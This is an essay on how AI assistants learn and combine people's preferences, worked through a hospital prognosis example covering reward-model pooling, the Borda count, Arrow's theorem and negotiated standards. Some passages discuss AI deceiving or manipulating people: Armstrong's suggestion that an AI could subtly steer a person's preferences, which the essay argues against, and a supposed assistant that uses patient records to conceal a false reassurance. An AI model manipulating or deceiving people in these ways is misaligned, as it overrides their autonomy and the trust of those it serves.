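One problem is how to weight the preferences. Bashir can say whether having his daughter present matters more to him than getting his results a week sooner, because both wishes are his, but neither he nor Ana can say in the same way whether her wish is stronger than his. Meta-preferences are another problem. Bashir may ask that his own fear of bad news count for less, but that gives him no authority to discount what Ana wants. The agenda also has designers set some rules in advance when the person has no view on them, and with several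 people, those choices will suit some better than others.

If a developer ignores all this, the repaired formula can cancel out opposing preferences. Let g be the score for giving the figure now minus the score for giving it later. Ana asks for g = 1 and Bashir for g = −1, each with a weight of 1. The energy, (1 − g)² + (−1 − g)², is lowest at g = 0, so the two options tie, as they would in a reward model that pooled their answers.

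A developer who keeps the separate comparisons can distinguish conflict from indifference, which she can't do from the single tied score. The conflicting comparisons leave an energy of 2 at g = 0, whereas two people with no preference would leave none.

### What a record of statements allows

Suppose the assistant keeps this entry for Bashir: "Wants the truth, but no numbers in the first conversation, and wants his daughter in the room." He can read it and object, for example, that it applied to a cancer diagnosis and not to a routine blood test, or that he and his daughter have since fallen out. He couldn't check a reward model's score for a gentle reply in the same way, because the score doesn't show how his answers affected it.

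A person can also withdraw a statement. If the assistant relies on a record of each person's statements, the developer can delete the entry and the assistant can redo any conclusions that depended on it. In a pooled model, the person's answers have adjusted the same parameters as everyone else's, so the only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them.

A record also shows where nobody has stated a preference, such as on what to tell a fifteen-year-old patient about their prognosis. A reward model would still give a score for that case. Developers can train models to estimate their own uncertainty, but a model may assign high confidence to a case nobody was asked about because it resembles others. A patient is entitled to know whether the assistant is acting on what she said she wants or on what it infers she would want. Moral graphs, which record which values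 people consider wiser in a given context, similarly allow conclusions to be traced back to people's statements.

Armstrong adds a reason to record explanations as well as answers. Every method of learning preferences fails somewhere, and developers are tempted to add a caveat for each failure they notice. But there may be failures they could not have foreseen, and a list of caveats alone gives the AI no guidance on those. If each correction includes the reason for it, such as that the person was saving face or had considered only part of the situation, the AI has some chance of recognising the same fault elsewhere. A patient who corrects her own entry is a good source of such reasons.

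However, people can't inspect the whole system just by reading the entries. The assistant could store Chloe's words about false reassurance exactly and still take them to rule out any mention of hope. She would find nothing wrong with the entry, so to catch the mistake, she also needs the assistant to tell her what it plans to do based on it. People also misreport their preferences, and Armstrong warns that stated ones are often dishonest. A patient may tell a hospital that she wants the full truth because that seems the brave thing to say.

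People also dislike being told what they want. Armstrong predicts that if an AI tells us "this is what you really prefer", we will almost inevitably answer "no!". He suggests letting the person help construct the function that describes her preferences, so that she is more willing to accept it. But he also suggests that once the designers are confident the function is pretty safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't simply let people change the function, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and want to rebel more.

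The commenter has the stronger argument. If an AI is allowed to keep persuading a person until she accepts its summary of her, her acceptance is no longer evidence that the summary is right. The argument for explicit statements depends on people being able to reject the AI's summary of them, even when the AI is fairly confident that they are mistaken.

### Spreading an insight without a common core

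A developer who wants to use what she learned from Ana and Bashir in other hospitals would normally look for what their cases have in common and write it down as a rule. Sahil, a researcher who leads the High Actuation Spaces project, questions that habit in a series of posts on what he calls live theory. He observes that theories usually generalise by using a variable. Someone finds a pattern that holds across cases, leaves a blank for whatever differs, and lets each user fill it in. He asks whether there is another way to generalise.

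Sahil argues that software, laws and textbooks have spread by copying a fixed structure because making a new version for everybody was too expensive. He expects AI that is only mildly creative, but very cheap and fast, to turn informal instructions into finished products on demand. People could then pass on the spirit of an idea and let the AI build a version for each place. He objects to relying on "cores" and "invariants" because they capture only what all cases share. *Scaling What Used Not to Scale*, another writer's introduction to live theory, presents it as a successor to systematic thinking for problems that depend on context.

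In one example, an economist would write down results and the intuitions behind them, and an AI would turn these into a different textbook for each reader, with examples suited to that reader's background. Similarly, good translation tools would let strangers talk to one another while keeping their own languages, instead of relying on the usual solution of a universal language.

A colleague in the same project applies the idea to law under the name of live governance. He describes a trade-off in how people share rules. Local customs draw on the knowledge of those who live by them but are hard for outsiders to use. A legal code reaches everyone, but most of the people it governs have little say in what it contains. As a warning, he cites the political scientist James C. Scott's account of how nineteenth-century German governments replaced old forests with uniform plantations that were easier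 to manage and tax. Timber yields rose at first, but the forests later began to die.

Under live governance, a building regulation might state only a goal, such as that 90% of new houses should withstand a once-in-a-century natural disaster. A builder would show her plans to an AI, which would judge whether they were adequate for that area and recommend changes. In another example, people's AI assistants notice that their users all get hay fever from the trees in one park, put the users in touch with each other, and help them draft a proposal to the council.

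Applied to preferences, the idea would let the assistant pass on Ana's and Bashir's statements with their reasons, and work out what they suggest for each new patient without first reducing them to a rule about when patients want figures. This is attractive because the obvious rule, "ask the patient", is of no use when the patient is unconscious, but the reasons may still help.

But an AI that rewrites a textbook for a seventeen-year-old still relies on general knowledge, learned from many other people, about what seventeen-year-olds know. The building regulation also applies the same 90% standard everywhere, and only the means of reaching it vary. Live theory therefore moves the generalising from a written rule into the AI that does the adapting. That may well produce better answers, but a written rule is easier to inspect. If the assistant adapts Bashir's reasons in a thousand ways, somebody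 still has to check that each version keeps his meaning.

Supporters of the idea see some of these difficulties. *Live Governance*, a Manifund page seeking $6,000 for one day of research a week over six months, includes technical demands beyond what AI can soon do and the difficulty of balancing local adaptation with coherence across the whole system in its list of the most likely causes of failure.

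The practical work is at an early stage. *Autostructures* (2025) reports that a dozen volunteer researchers in a related programme produced ten prototype interfaces. One tool from that programme, described in Adiga's *Live Conversational Threads*, lets people mark insights in a research conversation and turn them into formal statements suited to their own context. Such tools might one day help a hospital record what patients mean, but they are research aids and do not yet provide evidence about learning preferences.

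### Knowing a person and caring about her

A commenter on the live theory posts raised a more basic doubt. Sahil describes the danger from AI largely as a lack of sensitivity to particular people and places. The commenter pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely sensitive to context, but would use that sensitivity for its own goals. Skilled fraudsters also pay close attention to people in order to exploit them.

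Sahil accepts the danger, saying that a torture chamber designed for one person is probably a lot worse than one designed for nobody in particular. He answers that by "sensitivity" he means more than picking up information. A system is sensitive to something, in his sense, when that thing's meaning prompts "responsive caring action", so a system moved only by its own goals is insensitive to other people's goals. He agrees that giving existing machinery more local information doesn't produce such care. He says live theory is partly meant to address how to get an AI to take on particular values, but acknowledges that his post gives very few concrete details.

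The commenter accepted the definition but wanted a separate word, perhaps "adaptability", for the narrower ability to respond to context. He also distinguished learning a person's concepts from adopting her values, which the reply had conflated, since an AI can understand exactly what she means by "good" and then do the opposite.

That distinction matters for triangulation because detailed statements supply only the narrower ability. An assistant told that Chloe would never forgive a false reassurance can avoid giving her one. If its real aim were to keep patients calm, it could also use that information to make sure she never found out about one. An assistant trained with a pooled reward model would have less information about her and be less able to tailor a deception to her. So a hospital that keeps individual records also needs some independent assurance about what the assistant is trying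 to do, and limits on who can use the records and for what, because patients' statements provide neither.

### Inferring what a person has not said

Even a well-meaning assistant will have few statements to work with. Ana has told it about one business and one illness, and she will face hundreds of decisions she never mentioned. A developer could supplement her statements with other people's answers (partial pooling). The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes drawing on what else the AI already knows about the same person.

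De Font-Reaulx starts from the idea that people want many things for the sake of other things they want. Miriam values being vaccinated against flu because she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. An AI with information about that goal and belief can infer that she will value the vaccine, even if she has never mentioned it. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary utility functions hide this structure, because they represent how much she values each outcome but not that she values one for the sake of the other. Much work on learning values from behaviour also leaves this out. A system that observes her getting the injection may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and so fail to learn that she wants to avoid flu.

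He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is whatever the person values in o for its own sake, and each xᵢ is something that o affects. The impact is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the same thing if o doesn't happen, using the person's own beliefs about the chances. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0, and she thinks that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

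The same calculation extends Ana's statement to an illness she never discussed. Suppose that winding up her business in time is worth 100 to her and failing is worth 0. She puts her chances at 90% if she hears her prognosis for heart failure now and 50% if she hears it later, so the impact of hearing now is 40. If the unpleasantness of hearing a blunt figure is itself worth −10, the total is 30, and the assistant should expect her to want the figure. Once she has sold the business, the impact is zero and the total is −10, so the assistant should stop relying on her old request and ask again. If it had stored only "Ana wants figures at once", it would have got this case wrong, so the method suits a record that includes her reasons. The method also shows exactly which conclusions no longer hold when she withdraws a reason.

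The formula overvalues earlier steps in longer chains. Suppose hearing now is the only way for Ana to meet a buyer, and meeting the buyer is necessary for a sale worth 100 and guarantees it. The meeting then gets a value of 100 and its absence gets −100, because each is valued by its difference from the other. Hearing now is then worth the difference between those two values, 200, which is twice the value of the sale it leads to. A developer could correct this by counting each gain over its alternative only once. The mistake resembles the one in Armstrong's first method, which also counted the same preference twice, and it does not undermine the main idea.

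A harder question is where the first values come from. De Font-Reaulx says he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from the cousin's concern for his health and bodily integrity. But he knows nothing about the cousin in particular, so he must be attributing those concerns to him based on what people are generally like. The example shows that values can follow from other values, but that the chain may begin with a generalisation over people. With Ana, the assistant can start from her own words, though it still needs general knowledge to interpret them.

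De Font-Reaulx is sceptical about population statistics. He grants that they work well in some areas, such as predicting what music a Spotify user will like, and he cites a proposal to predict the wishes of patients who can no longer express them. But many situations are too personal for other people's choices to be a reliable guide, and there is no data for events without precedent, such as a new kind of catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of methods that only match people by their past choices. It is weaker against a large language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about why people want things and could apply the same sort of means-and-ends reasoning to an unprecedented case.

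It is also easier to predict people's choices from their desires and beliefs than to infer their desires from their choices. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine works, we can reasonably expect her to want it. De Font-Reaulx thinks that an observer who sees her get the injection can also infer that she wants to avoid flu. But she might be protecting a frail grandmother or satisfying an employer, and each of those reasons would lead to different choices later. The language models in the Deep Value Benchmark failed to overcome this difficulty. A stated reason resolves it more easily than further inference.

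False beliefs are a further problem. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help a man get cigarettes if he smokes because he wrongly thinks it harmless. Under Armstrong's agenda, if someone wants to date a particular person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI would record the wish for happiness and respect, and steer him away if the relationship would bring neither. An assistant that keeps statements open to correction can be less intrusive. It can tell Ana that a sale usually takes four months, not two, and let her decide whether she still wants the figure today.

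De Font-Reaulx reports no experiment. He cites a large body of neuroscience in which people's choices fit calculations of expected value, but that research doesn't show that an AI can recover the calculation from a few remarks. Such a calculation also can't produce the things a person wants for their own sake. Bashir may want his daughter in the room because she will remember what the doctor said, and an assistant might have guessed that from his other worries. If he simply wants her there, the assistant can only learn this from him or guess it from what other fathers want.

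## How disagreement between people is combined

A hospital needs a default way to give a prognosis to patients who haven't said what they want, and any default has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions. Pooling people's preferences applies one such rule, which can favour a reply that leaves patients worse off on average.

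### A majority for bluntness, an average against it

Suppose that 60% of patients would gain 2 units of utility from a blunt prognosis instead of a gentle one, while the other 40% would lose 4. Assume for now that a unit means the same for everyone. On average, bluntness changes a patient's utility by

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4,

so a developer who wants patients to do as well as possible on average should choose the gentle reply.

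The developer sees only which replies raters choose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who gains 2 from bluntness picks the blunt reply 88.1% of the time, and one who loses 4 picks it 1.8% of the time. If the raters are a fair sample of the patients, the blunt reply's share of the choices is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536, or 53.6%.

A pooled reward model matches the 53.6% preference for the blunt reply by scoring it ln(0.536 / 0.464) ≈ 0.14 above the gentle one. Training on those scores makes the assistant blunter, even though bluntness leaves patients worse off on average.

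The sign flips because the S-shaped curve flattens towards its ends. A gain of 2 puts a rater's chance of choosing the blunt reply 38 percentage points above an even split, while a loss of 4 puts it only 48 points below. Each rater in the minority therefore has twice as much at stake as one in the majority but only about a quarter more influence, which isn't enough to make up for the minority's smaller numbers. Even if each of them stood to lose 40, the blunt reply would still get 52.8% of the choices.

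More data of the same kind would not help, because a population in which everyone slightly preferred bluntness, by 0.14, would produce identical anonymous data, with the same 53.6%. The blunt reply would be right for that population but is wrong for this one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone when there is "hidden context". This is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the model doesn't see, such as who the rater is.

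One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on user feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

### The voting rule inside pooled training

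Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify the rule that pooling applies. With unlimited data, the learned scores put replies in the same order as their *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election, Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below her. For a set of n replies, the equivalent is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a preferred to b),

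where the sum runs over the replies b in the set. This is the average chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to another reply.

Training adjusts each reply's score until the share of comparisons the reply is predicted to win matches the share it actually wins. A higher score means a higher predicted share, so replies that win more often end up with higher scores.

With only two replies, this amounts to a majority vote. A third reply can change the winner. Suppose 60% of raters rank the replies blunt, gentle, evasive, from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them gentle, evasive, blunt. For simplicity, assume that everyone always chooses according to their ranking.

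| Reply | Wins against blunt | Wins against gentle | Wins against evasive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle reply gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the blunt reply to each of the others. Voting theorists call an option that wins every head-to-head comparison a *Condorcet winner*, and the Borda count does not always select it. If the developer removed the evasive reply, which is nobody's first choice, the blunt reply would win.

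The gentle reply may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is equivalent to converting each person's utilities into percentiles and averaging those, which limits how much a few people with extreme preferences can affect the result. They accept that this could be good or bad, because the extreme preference might be a poor student's need for a grant or something dangerous. They also prove that pooling ranks replies by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. This condition fails in the prognosis example, because many people gain a little from bluntness and fewer lose a lot.

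People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. The 60% who favour bluntness could claim to prefer the evasive reply to the gentle one. The gentle reply would then win only 40% of its comparisons and the evasive reply 50%, so the blunt reply would come first with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users whose feedback shapes their own assistant might have more.

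The result about the Borda count is older than RLHF, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits it partly to work from 2009. The result describes an ideal case. Halpern notes that real developers have few comparisons and must fit one function across many different requests, which obscures the rule their training follows.

Restricting the reward model can introduce further errors. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies linear models, which score a reply by a weighted sum of its features. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a linear model can score b above a when everyone prefers a, even with the best possible training. An unrestricted model never makes this error. A rule based on Copeland's voting method, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority, avoids the error and also respects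 majority preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with another fix, which gives some comparisons more weight in training.

These repairs would not help the 40% in the prognosis example, because the majority wants bluntness. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a measure that accounts for the strength of preferences. It divides the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee. It looks for a way of responding that no alternative would beat in a majority of comparisons, and its worst ratio is about β/2, where β describes how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in utility. RLHF's worst ratio is at least about β. When training also limits how far the assistant can move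 from the original model, RLHF's ratio can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs of responses. These worst-case ratios don't measure how much utility a typical assistant loses.

A developer may at least be able to detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each reply a range of scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting people's judgements. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had been told to pick the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The models weren't given the instruction each rater had followed. In one version, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

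Using the ranges also made the reward model less likely to favour harmful replies. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Judging each reply by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4% in the better of two versions. However, the hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, which is probably much easier to detect than the many differences between people.

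### What it takes to serve the average

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider a system that serves several types of user but can't tell which type it is talking to. They conclude that the best single way of responding to the whole population is the one that maximises the average of the types' reward functions, subject to the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

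Shirali and colleagues argue for a weighted sum because people's choices don't reveal the absolute level of their scores. Suppose Ana's scores are 2 for the blunt reply and 0 for the gentle one, and Bashir's are 0 and 4. Adding 10 to both of one person's scores would change none of that person's choices, so the developer can't tell from the data which version is correct. Now consider a rule that favours whoever has the lower score. If Ana's scores are 10 higher, the rule picks the gentle reply, which Bashir prefers. If Bashir's are 10 higher, it picks the blunt one, which Ana prefers. A weighted sum picks the same reply in every version, because the added constant raises both replies' totals equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums have this property, and they regard equal weights as the natural choice.

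The proof shows what comparisons can support, not what is fair. A developer who thinks the worst-off should count most has a reason to collect other information about how patients are doing. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and say a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

An example from Shirali and colleagues shows why the average is contestable. Type A strongly favours long summaries (scoring short, medium and long at 0, 1 and 4), type B strongly favours short ones (4, 1, 0), and type C slightly prefers medium (0, 1, 0). The average favours short and long equally, but pooled training favours medium, which they call "mediocrity promotion". Yet medium would beat either alternative in a majority vote, by two types to one. Whether it is a mediocre choice or a sensible compromise depends on how much A's and B's stronger preferences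 should count.

Their other complaint about pooling, that the Borda count depends on which replies the developer happened to compare, is harder to dispute. In the example with the evasive reply, if blunt and gentle replies are equally common, the gentle one wins only when evasive replies make up more than a fifth of the data, and how often a developer samples evasive replies has nothing to do with what patients want.

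To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treated the possible answers as options, and estimated how much each political group favoured each one. A different mix of comparisons could change the Borda order for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. In half of the cases where the order changed, shifting less than 23% of the comparisons to other options was enough. An assistant would not be choosing between answers to a survey question, such as how likely someone is to buy an electric car, so these figures are better evidence that the ranking is fragile than of how often chatbots go wrong.

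To learn the average, a developer needs to know something about who gave which answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous data is not enough in general, and that no estimator of the usual kind can even recover how much people's preferences vary. The ranges in distributional preference learning must therefore depend partly on the shape of the distribution the developer assumes.

Knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person is enough to distinguish two populations that look identical in anonymous data, without any names, ages or diagnoses. In the prognosis example, a rater who makes the comparison twice, independently, will give the same answer both times about 86% of the time. In the population where everyone slightly prefers bluntness, this would happen only about 50% of the time.

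Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let m be the average difference in reward between two replies and V its variance across people. The corrected prediction of how often people choose the first reply is

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ measures how the S-curve bends. Standard DPO leaves out the second term. The correction is an approximation, and it works less well when people disagree strongly. On the prognosis numbers, the true variance is 8.64, but the formula for estimating it from paired answers gives only about 3, which is too low to reverse the preference for bluntness. This may be why, in their simulation, a stronger correction than the theory recommends worked better.

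With an answer from every type of user on every comparison, a developer can learn the best response for the average exactly, but at a high price. The method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose a panel of five has three members who gain 2 from bluntness and two who lose 4. The odds of a unanimous vote for the blunt reply, as against a unanimous vote for the gentle one, are

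e^(2 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4) = e^(−2), or about 1 to 7.

The exponent is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, so unanimous votes give its sign correctly. But this panel would be unanimous only about once in 540 votes, and the developer would have to discard the rest. The method also relies on people sometimes choosing the reply they like less, at exactly the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss function of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard all the disagreements.

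The method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on comparisons by three simulated types of people, who wanted long, short or medium-length text. Standard reward learning agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test cases, and the new method on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To build the training data, simulated answers were drawn for each pair of replies until all three types agreed. The experiment therefore shows the method's benefit but not its main expense, since each extra round is free in a simulation but would cost money with real people.

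The more practical alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type of person, average the models' scores, and use the averages to relabel the data. This method uses all the answers, but the developer has to identify the types and pay to train and store several models. It still generalises over people, but it needs a record of which type of person gave each answer.

### When nobody contradicts anybody

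A developer who triangulates keeps such a record from the start but still needs a rule for shared decisions. Suppose the hospital's leaflet can open with survival figures (A), treatment options (B) or other patients' stories (C). Ana says only that she prefers A to B, Bashir only that he prefers B to C, and Chloe only that she prefers C to A. No two of them have compared the same pair, so nobody has contradicted anybody, but no ranking of the three openings fits all the statements, because it would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

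If one person had made all three statements, the assistant could point out the inconsistency and ask her to reconsider, but here each person is consistent. Any two of the statements are compatible, so dropping one would produce a ranking, but nothing in the record indicates which one to drop. Armstrong's repaired formula, which finds scores as close as possible to every request, gives all three openings the same score, as does a pooled reward model.

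The assistant can ask for the missing comparisons. It might learn that Ana and Bashir both rank the openings A, B, C, and that Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats both B and C by majority, and the circle appeared only because the assistant had asked too few questions. But it might instead learn that Ana ranks them A, B, C, Bashir ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the circle remains even though everyone has compared every pair.

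The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such trouble. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, each of whom ranks every option. Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of these rankings into one collective ranking and meets three conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
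- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all three conditions. The Borda count violates the second, as when the evasive reply changed the order of the other two replies. Majority voting on each pair can fail to produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

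The proof uses the same circle. A group is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree. By the first condition, the whole population is decisive. The conditions also imply that a group that gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees will get its way on every pair. Suppose a decisive group is divided into two parts. The first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part has got its way against everyone else. If it doesn't, it must put B above A, and the second part has got its way against everyone else. Either way, one of the parts is decisive by itself. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

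Triangulation works from partial statements, while Arrow's theorem assumes complete rankings. This difference alone doesn't avoid the theorem, because a general rule also has to work if people turn out to have complete rankings. A developer can avoid it by allowing the combined ranking to be partial. For example, the rule could put X above Y only when everyone prefers X, and otherwise leave the two unranked. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a common fallback of this kind, the "Pareto front", which is the set of options where no alternative would be better for one person without being worse for another.

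When people state only some of their preferences, the developer also has to decide how the assistant should treat their silence on the rest. Everyone who compared A with B preferred A, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. If the assistant treats silence as consent, it ends up with the circular ranking again. If it requires everyone's actual agreement, it can't rank any of the three openings. The second policy is safer but settles fewer questions. It would still rule out a leaflet of comforting untruths, which Ana, Bashir and Chloe all reject, but the hospital would have to choose the opening in some other way.

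### Whether one person's preference is stronger than another's

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. If a developer knows that 40% of patients lose twice as much from bluntness as the other 60% gain, she can add up the gains and losses, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies. But adding them up requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement on a common scale that one person's preference is stronger than another's.

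Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the best-known argument for adding utilities, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that everyone has the same beliefs and that both the people and the AI follow the standard rules of expected utility. If the AI must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all of Ana's utilities would change none of her choices, but it would double her influence on the sum. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. But using equal weights requires first deciding what counts as one unit of utility for each person. In the prognosis example, if each unit for the 60% is worth one and a half of the other group's, the average effect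 of bluntness is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = +0.2, and the blunt reply becomes the better one.

The method of Shirali and colleagues estimates the size of each type's rewards from choices, which appears to avoid this problem. But it assumes that all types follow the same S-curve, so it treats a preference as strong if a person expresses it consistently. A patient who always picks the reply with better punctuation would count as caring deeply about punctuation. A patient too ill to read both replies carefully would seem to have hardly any preference, even if the difference matters a great deal to her.

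Different people's preferences can sometimes be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who finds wearing a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first didn't wear it. Almost anyone would say the second person's preference should count for more. They argue that such comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply. A record of people's reasons is more useful here than a record of their choices. If Ana explains that she has a business to wind up and Bashir that he wants his daughter beside him, other people can at least discuss which matters more. The discussion won't produce a unit of measurement, though, and they may still disagree afterwards.

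### Negotiated standards instead of combined preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that combining preferences is the wrong goal for an AI. They note that raters in RLHF usually judge whether a reply meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than stating what they want for themselves. Their answers are therefore evidence about the standard, and the best way to combine them depends on what the developer is trying to find out.

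Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Counting everyone equally makes sense for measuring enjoyment, but when deciding what the model should do, it may be right to give copyright holders a veto. Most raters may also miss some kinds of demeaning language. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest relying more on the people it affects, partly because they tend to know more about the harm it does.

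One proposal is that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does, which includes admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, helping her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and refusing to harm others on her behalf. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but the proposal treats that as a separate task from learning how to assist.

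For the hospital, the standard might be that the assistant never says anything false about a prognosis and always asks before giving figures. Patients who want opposite replies could all accept this, and the developer would no longer have to decide whether 60% outweighs 40%. Much of the conflict in the prognosis example exists only because one reply has to serve everyone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give practical reasons for preferring a limited set of standards. An AI that maximised everyone's combined preferences would face an impossibly large calculation, and its developers would need to be far more impartial than their commercial incentives allow. Such an AI would also concentrate a great deal of power in one system. A limited set of standards is easier to learn, and ordinary people can discuss it without settling every detail of the training. People should also find it easier to agree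 on a few principles than on a scale that compares every possible outcome for everyone.

People may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that each group can use its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. They also suggest that an AI could follow the standards people would agree to if they negotiated, since actual negotiation is slow and expensive. This second suggestion brings back the original problem, because the AI needs either a general model of people or particular people's statements to work out what patients would agree to, and a mistake in either would affect the supposed agreement.

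Arrow's theorem also partly applies to negotiation. A committee's votes on three draft standards can form a cycle, just as votes on three leaflets can. But negotiators, unlike Arrow's voters, can write a fourth draft, trade a concession on one point for a gain on another, or change their minds after hearing someone's reasons. "Ask first" is like a fourth draft because it wasn't among the replies that raters compared.

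Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, take a related view in the essay *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject the assumption that people would eventually agree on values if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. In their quilt, an image borrowed from the philosopher Richard Rorty, the patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the conventions, laws and institutions that let them live together. For example, a court can settle a dispute if the losing side accepts the procedure, even when it thinks the ruling is wrong.

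Leibo and colleagues argue that an assistant built to suit every setting has to be bland enough for the strictest one. They would let communities adapt the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets, and would divide authority between users, app developers, platforms and regulators. In one of their examples, which is close to the prognosis case, some communities value blunt speech as honest, while others expect people to be indirect and help one another save face. An assistant trained only on the norms of the blunt communities would seem rude in the others.

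Fewer people would then have to share one answer, but people within a community would still disagree. Bashir may come from a community that values indirectness and still want the truth in his second conversation. If the assistant takes its manners from his community, it generalises about him just as a reward model would. Some practices are also wrong however firmly a community supports them, and a theory that prioritises keeping the peace has little to offer the people they harm. Leibo and colleagues accept that a plural society needs to condemn some extreme acts, such as war crimes, but they describe this as a way of protecting coexistence, not as a universal moral truth.

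### Who takes part in the negotiation

An agreement reflects only what the people who made it were willing to accept. The hospital's managers, doctors and lawyers, and the company that sells the assistant, can all send someone to a meeting about the assistant's standards. The patients with the most at stake may be too ill to come. Future patients don't yet know they will need the assistant, and a fifteen-year-old may have nobody there who speaks for her rather than for her parents. If the managers and lawyers wrote the standard alone, they might prefer an assistant that refuses to discuss survival, because that carries the least legal risk.

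Pooling leaves out many of the same people as negotiation, but less visibly, because a negotiation has a list of participants and someone who isn't on it can complain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when a developer trains a system on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the system follows a hidden rule for combining those contractors' answers rather than society's preferences.

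Taking part in a negotiation may not be enough, because what people can get from it depends on what they can do if it fails. The company can sell its assistant to another hospital, but a seriously ill patient can't easily find another oncologist. The quilt essay's approach gives little protection against this, since Leibo and colleagues count coercion and the self-interest of powerful groups among the things that can hold a society together. Patients may go along with a bad standard for years because they have no alternative. Beyond stability, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that a developer can justify to each person affected, on grounds nobody could reasonably reject, and they acknowledge that this requires democratic institutions as well as better technology.

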